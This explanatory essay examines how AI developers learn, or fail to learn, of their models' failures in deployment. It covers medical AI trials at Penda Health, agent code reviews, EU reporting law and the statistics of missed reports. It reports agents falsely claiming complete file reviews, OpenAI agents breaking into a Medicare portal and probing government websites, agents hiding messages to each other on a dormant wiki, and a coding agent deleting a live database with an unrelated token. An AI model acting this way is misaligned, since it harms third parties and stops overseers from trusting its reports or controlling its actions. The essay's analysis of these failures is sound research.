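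Those examples have to come from someone who knows what happened. An integrator or operator could check its own database. The developer has the transcript but not the database, so to build a detector for pharmacy orders, it would first need pharmacies to report which orders had gone wrong.

Developers can detect some false reports from the transcript alone, because it contradicts them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing program, and to report how they had scoped the review. A program then checked which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

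In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding products, so their results probably resemble ordinary use more closely than most laboratory tests do. The four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code.

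Developers also look for this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its published safety reports, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems in its coding traffic.

Smyth and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but its task was easier than that of Advani's judges. It received the agent's report and the program's list of unopened files, and only had to decide whether the report was honest about them. A developer could run a similar check on its own coding product. This would be harder on API traffic, because agents often delegate some of the reading to other agents, and the researchers had to collect those agents' separate records before they could count the files. Without a reliable way to link requests, a developer might see that the main agent opened three of forty files and wrongly conclude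 that its claim to have reviewed them all was false.

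## Studies that measured outcomes as well as outputs

Smyth and colleagues could check an agent's claims against its own log, because the log showed which files it had opened. Researchers who want to know whether the finished work helped anyone need records made independently of the agent, such as a patient's answers in a phone call a week later or an app store's download counts. A few studies in medicine and software have collected such records as well as the model's output. In most of them, the output looked better than the outcomes.

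### People who ask a model about symptoms

A model's answer can fail to help because the person asking leaves something out or misreads the reply. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, language models working alone judged medical scenarios far more accurately than members of the public did with a model's help. People who used a model did no better than people who looked for information in their own way.

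A developer reading those conversations could find a reply that names the right illness and count it as a success, without knowing which illness the person settled on. But the participants worked from scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that they usually describe them worse. Medical benchmarks supply complete histories compiled by experts, while a real patient may be frightened and struggle to explain what is wrong.

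Later research has not settled how much a model helps patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited people through Google Health's phone app between November 2025 and May 2026. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two agents that guide patients as they prepare for an appointment. Every participant had one of these, so the study cannot show whether patients do better with a model than without one.

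### Fewer errors in Penda Health's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model at several points during a visit. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge. Penda developed the tool with the supplier of its medical records software and uses it in its own clinics, so it is both integrator and operator.

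*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits from early 2025, after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

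The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits, according to the physicians' ratings. If that is a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where clinicians didn't have the tool. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Many primary care complaints clear up whatever the clinician does, so most of these errors probably made no difference that patients would notice within eight days. Some could still matter later, such as a missed case of high blood pressure.

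The patients' answers are also a weak measure. Only about 39% of patients responded, and what they did next depended partly on whether they had got the medicine they wanted. Among patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Judging clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere would therefore have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

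### What OpenAI could have concluded from the requests

OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so it learned what happened to the patients. From the API traffic alone, it would have had only the notes and the model's replies. It could still have learned something from these, because when a clinician changed a prescription after a red warning, the change triggered a new request, and the reply might then be green.

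But Penda also ran the tool in what it called shadow mode for clinicians without access. The software sent their notes to the model and stored the replies without displaying them. To a developer, this traffic would have looked much like traffic from clinicians who read the warnings and ignored them. Roughly half of the visits in the study ran in shadow mode.

Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the notes, using the same instructions as the physicians. The three estimates of the fall in diagnostic errors were close. For treatment errors, the estimated fall was 21.5% based on GPT-4.1's grades, 19.1% based on o3's and 12.7% based on the physicians'. The physicians' figure is uncertain, with a range of about 7% to 18%.

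The grading models agreed with individual physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. They would therefore have passed the usual validation, which compares a model's labels with a person's, even though they probably overstated the benefit. Korom and colleagues suggest that the overstatement may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. AI Consult had been prompting clinicians to write notes that met one language model's criteria, and another language model then graded those notes.

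### A trial that measured recovery

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' recovery as their main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed the patients for 14 days. An expert panel decided which cases counted as treatment failures, such as a death or symptoms that had not gone away. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

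After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew unevenly on the clinics, one of which supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because slightly more patients in the group with the tool had a treatment failure. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

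The clinicians' notes improved much more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they agreed with the clinician were 74% higher with the tool for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written. A developer reading the same notes would be limited in the same way.

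A larger trial could give a firmer answer. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told WEMU that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, so it has enough patients for such a trial, but someone would have to follow them up. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can more easily attribute a change to a model when they measure something close to its output than when they measure deaths, which matter more to patients but have many other causes.

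It isn't clear how far these results apply elsewhere. Penda had its own data team, years of experience with decision software and managers who coached clinicians to use the tool. The tool used GPT-4o, a model several generations behind today's, and a clinician always made the final decision.

### Warnings that clinicians missed and mistakes that they caught

At first, the model's advice had little effect at Penda. In the first month of the 2025 study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda used GPT-4o as its default model throughout,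 so most of the improvement probably came from its own changes.

One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had produced several red warnings with advice to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. Red warnings did not yet appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Korom and colleagues judged that following the advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Someone who read only the request and the reply would have rated the reply as good.

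Clinicians also keep some harmful advice out of their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined an earlier version of the tool, which Penda used in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of these cases, and clinicians kept it out in the other 48. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a follow-up review found that the harmful advice had led to no adverse outcomes for patients.

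Judged by its outputs, the tool gave harmful advice in about one visit in 13, but nobody found a patient harmed by that advice. This is reassuring, but 67 cases are too few to rule out harm. If 4% of patients whose clinicians followed such advice came to harm, a sample of 67 would still include no harmed patients about one time in 15. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, but in 118 visits they removed a risk from their own first notes after the tool's feedback, so the tool may have prevented more harm than it caused.

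In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. Since the advice was mostly sound, many of the unjustified decisions were presumably failures to follow it. Clinicians need the freedom to overrule the tool to catch its mistakes, but at Penda they often used that freedom to ignore correct warnings.

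A minor suggestion can also lead to a very good outcome. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She got a yellow prompt, the level for small problems, to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicine. In the developer's records, this would be one of many minor suggestions. This is one story, and the trial gives no count of similar cases.

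### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can check a model's code within minutes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and an agent succeeds if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches for three of these projects. The maintainers judged 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

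The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

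Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. A developer that saw only the agent's session, which ended with every test passing, would probably have counted all of them as successes. The opposite mistake, in which a valid patch fails the tests, was rare. The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem.

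A reviewer who rejects a patch keeps bad code from reaching users and can help repair it. METR gave the agents one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so it does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. In practice, many of the rejected patches might have needed one more round, which would have taken more of the maintainer's time. The AI developer might see the reviewer's comments in a later request if the programmer passed them back to the agent, but would see nothing if the maintainer fixed the code by hand.

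The result may not hold for current models, since the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks and came from only three projects. METR found some evidence that agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but the trend weakened when METR left out models that were not the best of their time.

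### From code to software that people use

A reviewer can approve a patch that never reaches a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI coding tools. It compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier, because many programmers who seemed not to use AI at the time may have used it privately.

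The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task unattended. For programmers who adopted all three, activity at each stage of production changed as follows.

| Stage | Activity after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
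| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

Accounts of the study usually lead with the 2.8 times figure for commits, stated as a 180% increase. A developer that sells a coding agent can see the code its agent writes and often the commits, so its records cover the stages with the largest gains.

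Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human work at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

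Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human work. When *σ* is below 1, material and human work are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

If *θ* is 0.5 (an invented value), multiplying the output of one stage by 2.8 raises the output of the next by 24%. Even an unlimited increase would raise it by only 26%. In this model, a tool that writes code even faster would add almost nothing to releases unless it also reduced the work of reviewing and publishing. The formula holds human work fixed, although people can move the time they save to those later stages. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification.

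They also looked at what happened after release in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or user ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

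These results could occur even if agents wrote every program correctly, because the programmers might have left the programs unfinished or found that nobody wanted them. The researchers may also have missed some use, because a company's internal tools never appear in an app store and a script that tidies one person's files doesn't need a release. The estimates for individual programmers come mainly from public projects, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. The researchers also caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the figures may not carry over to other fields.

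The store figures cover all new apps, whether or not AI helped to write them, so they can't show how AI users' apps fared. Demirer and colleagues suggest that use stayed flat either because the additional apps are poor or because people need time to find them, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. An AI developer would have even less information, because a coding session often doesn't show whether the program ever reached a store or under what name.

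## How developers learn of failures, and what silence shows

If a program loses its users' data a month after a model writes it, the loss won't appear in the original coding session. The AI developer learns of such a failure only if someone reports it or the developer searches its own records.

### How the news arrives

Developers learn of failures most directly from user complaints. A ChatGPT user can complain to OpenAI, but the pharmacist with 450 surplus boxes complains to the software company that sold the agent. Users mostly report what they can see at the time, such as a wrong answer or a refusal. They rarely report mistakes that surface weeks later or harm someone else. Some mistakes please them, as inappropriate prescriptions seem to have pleased patients at Penda's clinics.

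A report from the integrator would be more useful, because the integrator can check its database as well as the conversation. But its engineers have little reason to write one. In the pharmacy case, an engineer solves the customer's problem by adding the missing unit. Reporting the failure to the developer would take time, might need the pharmacy's permission and would put in writing that the product had failed. Integrators probably write mostly about problems they can't fix themselves, such as a new model version that breaks their product. The developer would then hear more about faults that inconvenience integrators than about harm to anyone else.

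Affected third parties have a strong motive to complain, but they often don't know that a model was involved or whose it was. In spring 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted messages to each other there. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them. A moderator can reasonably delete unwanted posts without finding out who is behind them. The public learned of the episode in September, after researchers spotted the messages.

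Outside researchers can recognise a pattern that a moderator would take for spam. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) described six independent investigations which found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, identified 18 and thought it "almost certain" that there was more. Researchers who work this way find only agents that leave traces in public places, so they would miss one that orders medicine through a wholesaler's private system.

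The press depends on such researchers, on insiders and on people with a grievance, and it needs a story that readers will care about. It can also reveal failures that the developer already knew about. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A model's public record therefore depends on what the developer chooses to disclose as well as on what it knows.

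A developer can also search its old logs, but only for the channels it stores, only until it deletes the data, and only if it knows what to look for. An agent that works around a block on a website is fairly easy to search for, but a mistaken order for 500 boxes looks like any other order. The volume of data also makes searching slow. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* puts the data in OpenAI's current review at around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and reports that the work will take months. According to Outlook India, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was taking the cases in order of severity, so minor faults will be looked for last, if at all.

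### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

One case in this review has an unusually complete public timeline. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement about it. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI had given the model research questions like those users might ask, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, but it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

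The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. American accounts date the access to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | The agent gains unauthorised access | 0 |
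| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the case during a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email and starts to assess it | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness that the email described | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have learned of it | 92 |
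| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

The agent ran on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI had its record from the start but did not act on it for almost eight weeks. It began checking earlier runs for other affected organisations only after its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The check covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found the Medicare case much later or never.

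Services Australia had not noticed the breach either, so both organisations held evidence of it that they had not recognised. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the agency, and the delay had nothing to do with visibility. It then wrote to an address for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the government minister responsible later admitted that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but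 avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, and its review will go back to November 2025.

The content of the notice also changed. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (such as passwords and keys). *How we will do better for Australia*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The two documents may use the word differently. If they don't, OpenAI's first account of the incident was wrong on a point that matters a lot to the agency, even though the company had been working from its own records for a month.

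The delay would probably have mattered more if the agent had belonged to a customer. Under its default API terms, OpenAI would normally have deleted its abuse log of a 19 June request by about 19 July, more than three weeks before it found the Medicare case. The August search would then have found nothing unless a classifier had flagged the request or the customer had stored the conversation. Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI would have had almost no content to search from the start.

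A customer's agent would also have had some protection that this one lacked, because OpenAI runs monitors on most outside use of its most advanced models. A monitor might have caught an agent's break-in to a server within hours. So the comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the retention periods, at least for behaviour that resembles an attack.

### What outside researchers could see

Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, found similar activity without access to OpenAI's records. Some agents had fetched web pages through public services that keep a copy of the pages they load, including a Portuguese web archive, and those copies remained online. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) uses them to reconstruct what the agents had done.

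On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools. They included a crude hacking attempt, which failed. The requests matched a question in Google's public test of web research, which asked which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported racial harassment. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the combination of search terms needed to answer the question. Cable and colleagues infer from this that the agents had an ordinary research task and were trying to get it right.

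The researchers were less sure who was behind a second case. Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests on 28 May and 9 June, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were attempts to probe for weaknesses. The timing and methods resembled those of agents that Transluce had previously linked to OpenAI, but the researchers "do not confidently attribute" these attempts to the company. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* is equally cautious about attributing other newly identified activity in the report.

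The outside evidence has the opposite weakness to OpenAI's. Transluce could see the agents' requests but not their instructions or reasoning, so it calls the purpose of one set of queries unclear. It also had no records of agents that visited websites directly. The agents it did see came from one large developer, which ran them in bulk, and they were recognisable because they kept using the same few public services. An agent that a small integrator runs for a single customer, using a model accessed through a cloud company, would be much harder to trace to the model's developer.

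On 25 September, 100 days after the attempt, Transluce told the Department of Education about it. The department's checks found no effect on its website or databases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had contacted about other activity, was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. These answers suggest most of the activity did little harm. They also show how much an organisation can miss until someone tells it where to look, and a check three months later may need logs the organisation no longer has.

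Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported comparable incidents months after they occurred, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The delay is therefore not unique to OpenAI.

### What EU law requires firms to pass on

News of failures now depends on goodwill, and a legal duty to report could replace some of it. The EU's AI Act creates such duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education and the justice system, and safety components of certain regulated products.

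Under Article 26, an operator must monitor a high-risk system in use and keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that operators may supply.

But the "provider" in these articles is often the integrator. If the pharmacy's stock agent were a high-risk system, the pharmacy would have to inform the software company, which had already received its complaint. The articles do not require the software company to tell the model's developer.

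Article 25 mostly requires suppliers to inform integrators, rather than the reverse. The supplier of a component in a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. An amendment adopted in 2026 covers a company that makes someone else's system high-risk by changing its purpose. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The article does not require the downstream company to report failures back in either case.

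The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how those developers can comply, and developers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The code calls for developers to monitor their models after release and to collect incident reports and user feedback. It also recommends that they search sources such as media reports for serious incidents and make it easy for integrators and users to report them. The code places no matching duty on integrators to provide this information.

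The code mainly covers large-scale dangers and names four that every such developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that breaks into a government portal is close to two of these. Spoiled antibiotics are unrelated to all four and probably would not count as a serious incident either, because the Act reserves that term for events such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights.

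It can be unclear whether the high-risk duties apply to a given agent. A pharmacy stock agent probably falls outside the listed uses, but a general office agent may be covered. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft European Commission guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. Under the guidelines, a disclaimer alone is not enough when such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

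The same package of amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, firms that report failures mostly do so by choice, under a contract or because another law, such as the rules on medical devices, requires it.

### The arithmetic of a quiet record

Suppose an agent has done a million tasks and its developer has no failure on file. How many failures could there have been?

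A failure enters the developer's records as the model's only if someone notices it, someone traces it to an AI system, someone reports it to the developer, and the developer attributes it to the model. The last step can fail because an engineer who finds a missing unit, for example, has good reason to call it a fault in the integration. The probability *d* that a failure gets through all four steps is the product of the probabilities at each step, counting only the failures that got through the step before.

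Let *N* be the number of tasks and *p* the true share of tasks that fail. Each task then has a chance of *p* × *d* of adding a failure to the developer's file. The chance that *N* independent tasks add none is

(1 − *pd*)^*N*, which is very close to *e*^(−*Npd*) when *pd* is small.

This chance drops to 5% when *Npd* is about 3, since *e*^(−3) is 0.0498. If the true failure rate were higher than

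3 / (*N* × *d*),

an empty file would be surprising, because it would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When *d* is 1, it becomes 3/*N*, the "rule of three" that medical researchers use when a trial records no cases of a side effect.

With a million tasks and full visibility, the bound is three failures in a million. In an invented example, someone notices half of the failures, people trace 40% of those to an AI system and report 30% of the traced failures to the developer, and the developer records half of the reports as the model's fault. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the bound rises to 100 failures. If there were 100 failures and each had a 97% chance of going unrecorded, the chance that all 100 would go unrecorded is 0.97^100, or about one in 20.

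| Assumption | *d* | Failures in a million tasks that silence cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hears of every failure and records it correctly | 1 | Up to 3 |
| Someone notices half, and nothing goes missing after that | 0.5 | Up to 6 |
| The four invented chances above | 0.03 | Up to 100 |
| The same, but people notice only 5% of failures | 0.003 | Up to 1,000 |
| No one is in a position to notice | 0 | Any number |

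The last column gives an upper bound on the number of failures, not an estimate. The actual number could be zero, since a perfect agent would also produce no failure reports, or anything up to the bound, and occasionally it will be higher. When *d* is 0.03, a million tasks with no reported failures provide only as much evidence as 30,000 tasks that someone checked without finding a failure.

By the same formula, if a reporting duty led people to report every failure they had traced to an AI system, *d* would rise from 0.03 to 0.1 and the bound would fall from 100 to 30. The duty would do nothing about failures that nobody notices, which alone limit *d* to 0.5 in this example.

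Outsiders see only what the developer publishes, so failures can drop out at one more step. If the developer disclosed half of the failures it had on file, *d* for the public would be 0.015 and the bound would be 200. OpenAI warns against using its published reports to measure how often failures occur. When it released the first six, it said that they described individual instances and were not a full account of known cases, according to CNA.

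### Why no one knows *d*

To measure *d*, a developer would have to know how many failures it never heard about. It can't work that out from the known cases, which by definition exclude those failures. The Medicare case shows that news can take 12 weeks to reach the affected organisation, but not how many similar cases remain unreported in someone's logs.

Comparing two separate lists of incidents can sometimes help estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if outside researchers had found 20 incidents and the developer 30, with six on both lists, the estimated total would be roughly 20 × 30 / 6 = 100 (again with invented numbers). This works only if the lists are independent, and Transluce took some of its findings to OpenAI while OpenAI was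 reviewing its own logs. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither method could have found, which are the ones of most concern here.

*d* also differs greatly between kinds of failure. If an agent wipes a company's customer database, someone notices within the hour and looks for the cause. For such failures, *d* might be close to 1, so a lack of reports is good evidence that they are rare. Even if *d* were only 0.03, a billion tasks with no reports would limit their rate to about one in ten million tasks.

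Neither the agency nor the developer noticed the break-in at the Medicare portal, though it might seem to belong to the same group. Less visible failures are even harder to detect. Hardly any of the treatment errors that physicians found in Penda's records would have led to a complaint, since most patients felt better anyway.

For some failures, *d* may be zero. A job applicant whom a screening agent wrongly ranks 40th out of 200 gets the same rejection as the other unsuccessful applicants. The employer sees a list of good candidates, and nobody learns that a better one was left off. The patient who went home because the wholesaler had run out of antibiotics is in a similar position. When *d* is zero, a billion tasks with no reported failures provide no more evidence about such failures than a hundred do.

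The formula assumes that failures reach the developer independently, which is often untrue. Suppose all 100 failures come from one fault in one integrator's product, and a single engineer decides whether to write to the developer. If the engineer has a 3% chance of writing, the developer has a 97% chance of hearing nothing, compared with the 5% that the formula gives. In such cases, the number of separate products and customers matters more than the number of tasks.

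Delays in reporting also weaken the evidence that silence provides. If reports of failures take three months to arrive, a lack of complaints about last week's tasks is almost no evidence that they went well. When use of a model doubles every month, seven-eighths of all its tasks are less than three months old. A new model can therefore appear to have done many tasks with few failures, even though most of those tasks are too recent for complaints to have arrived.

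*d* can also rise, and then a developer's record gets worse without any change in its models. Transluce's data include agent activity from at least March 2026, months before OpenAI began its review. By the time of Mint's report, OpenAI had told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the increase in public reports over the summer may reflect more dangerous agents, since newer ones are more capable, but a good part of it must come from OpenAI and others starting to look.

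### The condition in IEC 61508

Engineers have a rule for this situation in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The standard allows a manufacturer to use a component because it has worked elsewhere for years, under the name "proven in use".

The operating history must come from the same version of the component, used under the same conditions as the new use or close enough ones. Above all, the manufacturer may count only periods in which users effectively detected and reported all failures of the component. The standard does not provide for estimating the share of missed failures and widening the bound to match.

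Under this rule, the pharmacy agent's first quiet year would not count as evidence, and neither would almost any record of a language model in other companies' products. Developers replace their models every few months, and integrators change the instructions and tools around them, so requiring the same version and similar conditions would exclude most of the history even if every failure had been reported.

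One can object that the rule is too strict for general-purpose software. It suits a valve controller, which has a few ways to fail that someone can list beforehand. Applied to a language model, it would exclude the evidence that obvious disasters are rare, along with the much weaker evidence about wrong quantities and bad rankings. A more workable reading would apply the rule to one kind of failure in one kind of use at a time. Penda's 2025 study would still fall short, because most patients did not respond to its follow-up. The later trial, which tracked patients' recovery, came much closer to meeting the rule for one tool in 16 clinics.

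## How failures are assigned to operators, integrators or the model

To count a component's failures, as IEC 61508 requires, someone must first decide which failures belong to it. This is fairly simple for a valve that sticks. When an AI agent does damage, the model usually chose a harmful step and the systems around it let that step take effect, so an investigator could reasonably name either as the cause. If the investigator names only the surrounding systems, the failure isn't counted against the model.

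### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was working on that software with Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That made PocketOS the operator, Anysphere the integrator and Anthropic the developer. A fourth company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's database.

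The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. To do that, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway one command, and within nine seconds the live database was gone, apparently with its recent backups.

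The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the first headlines implied.

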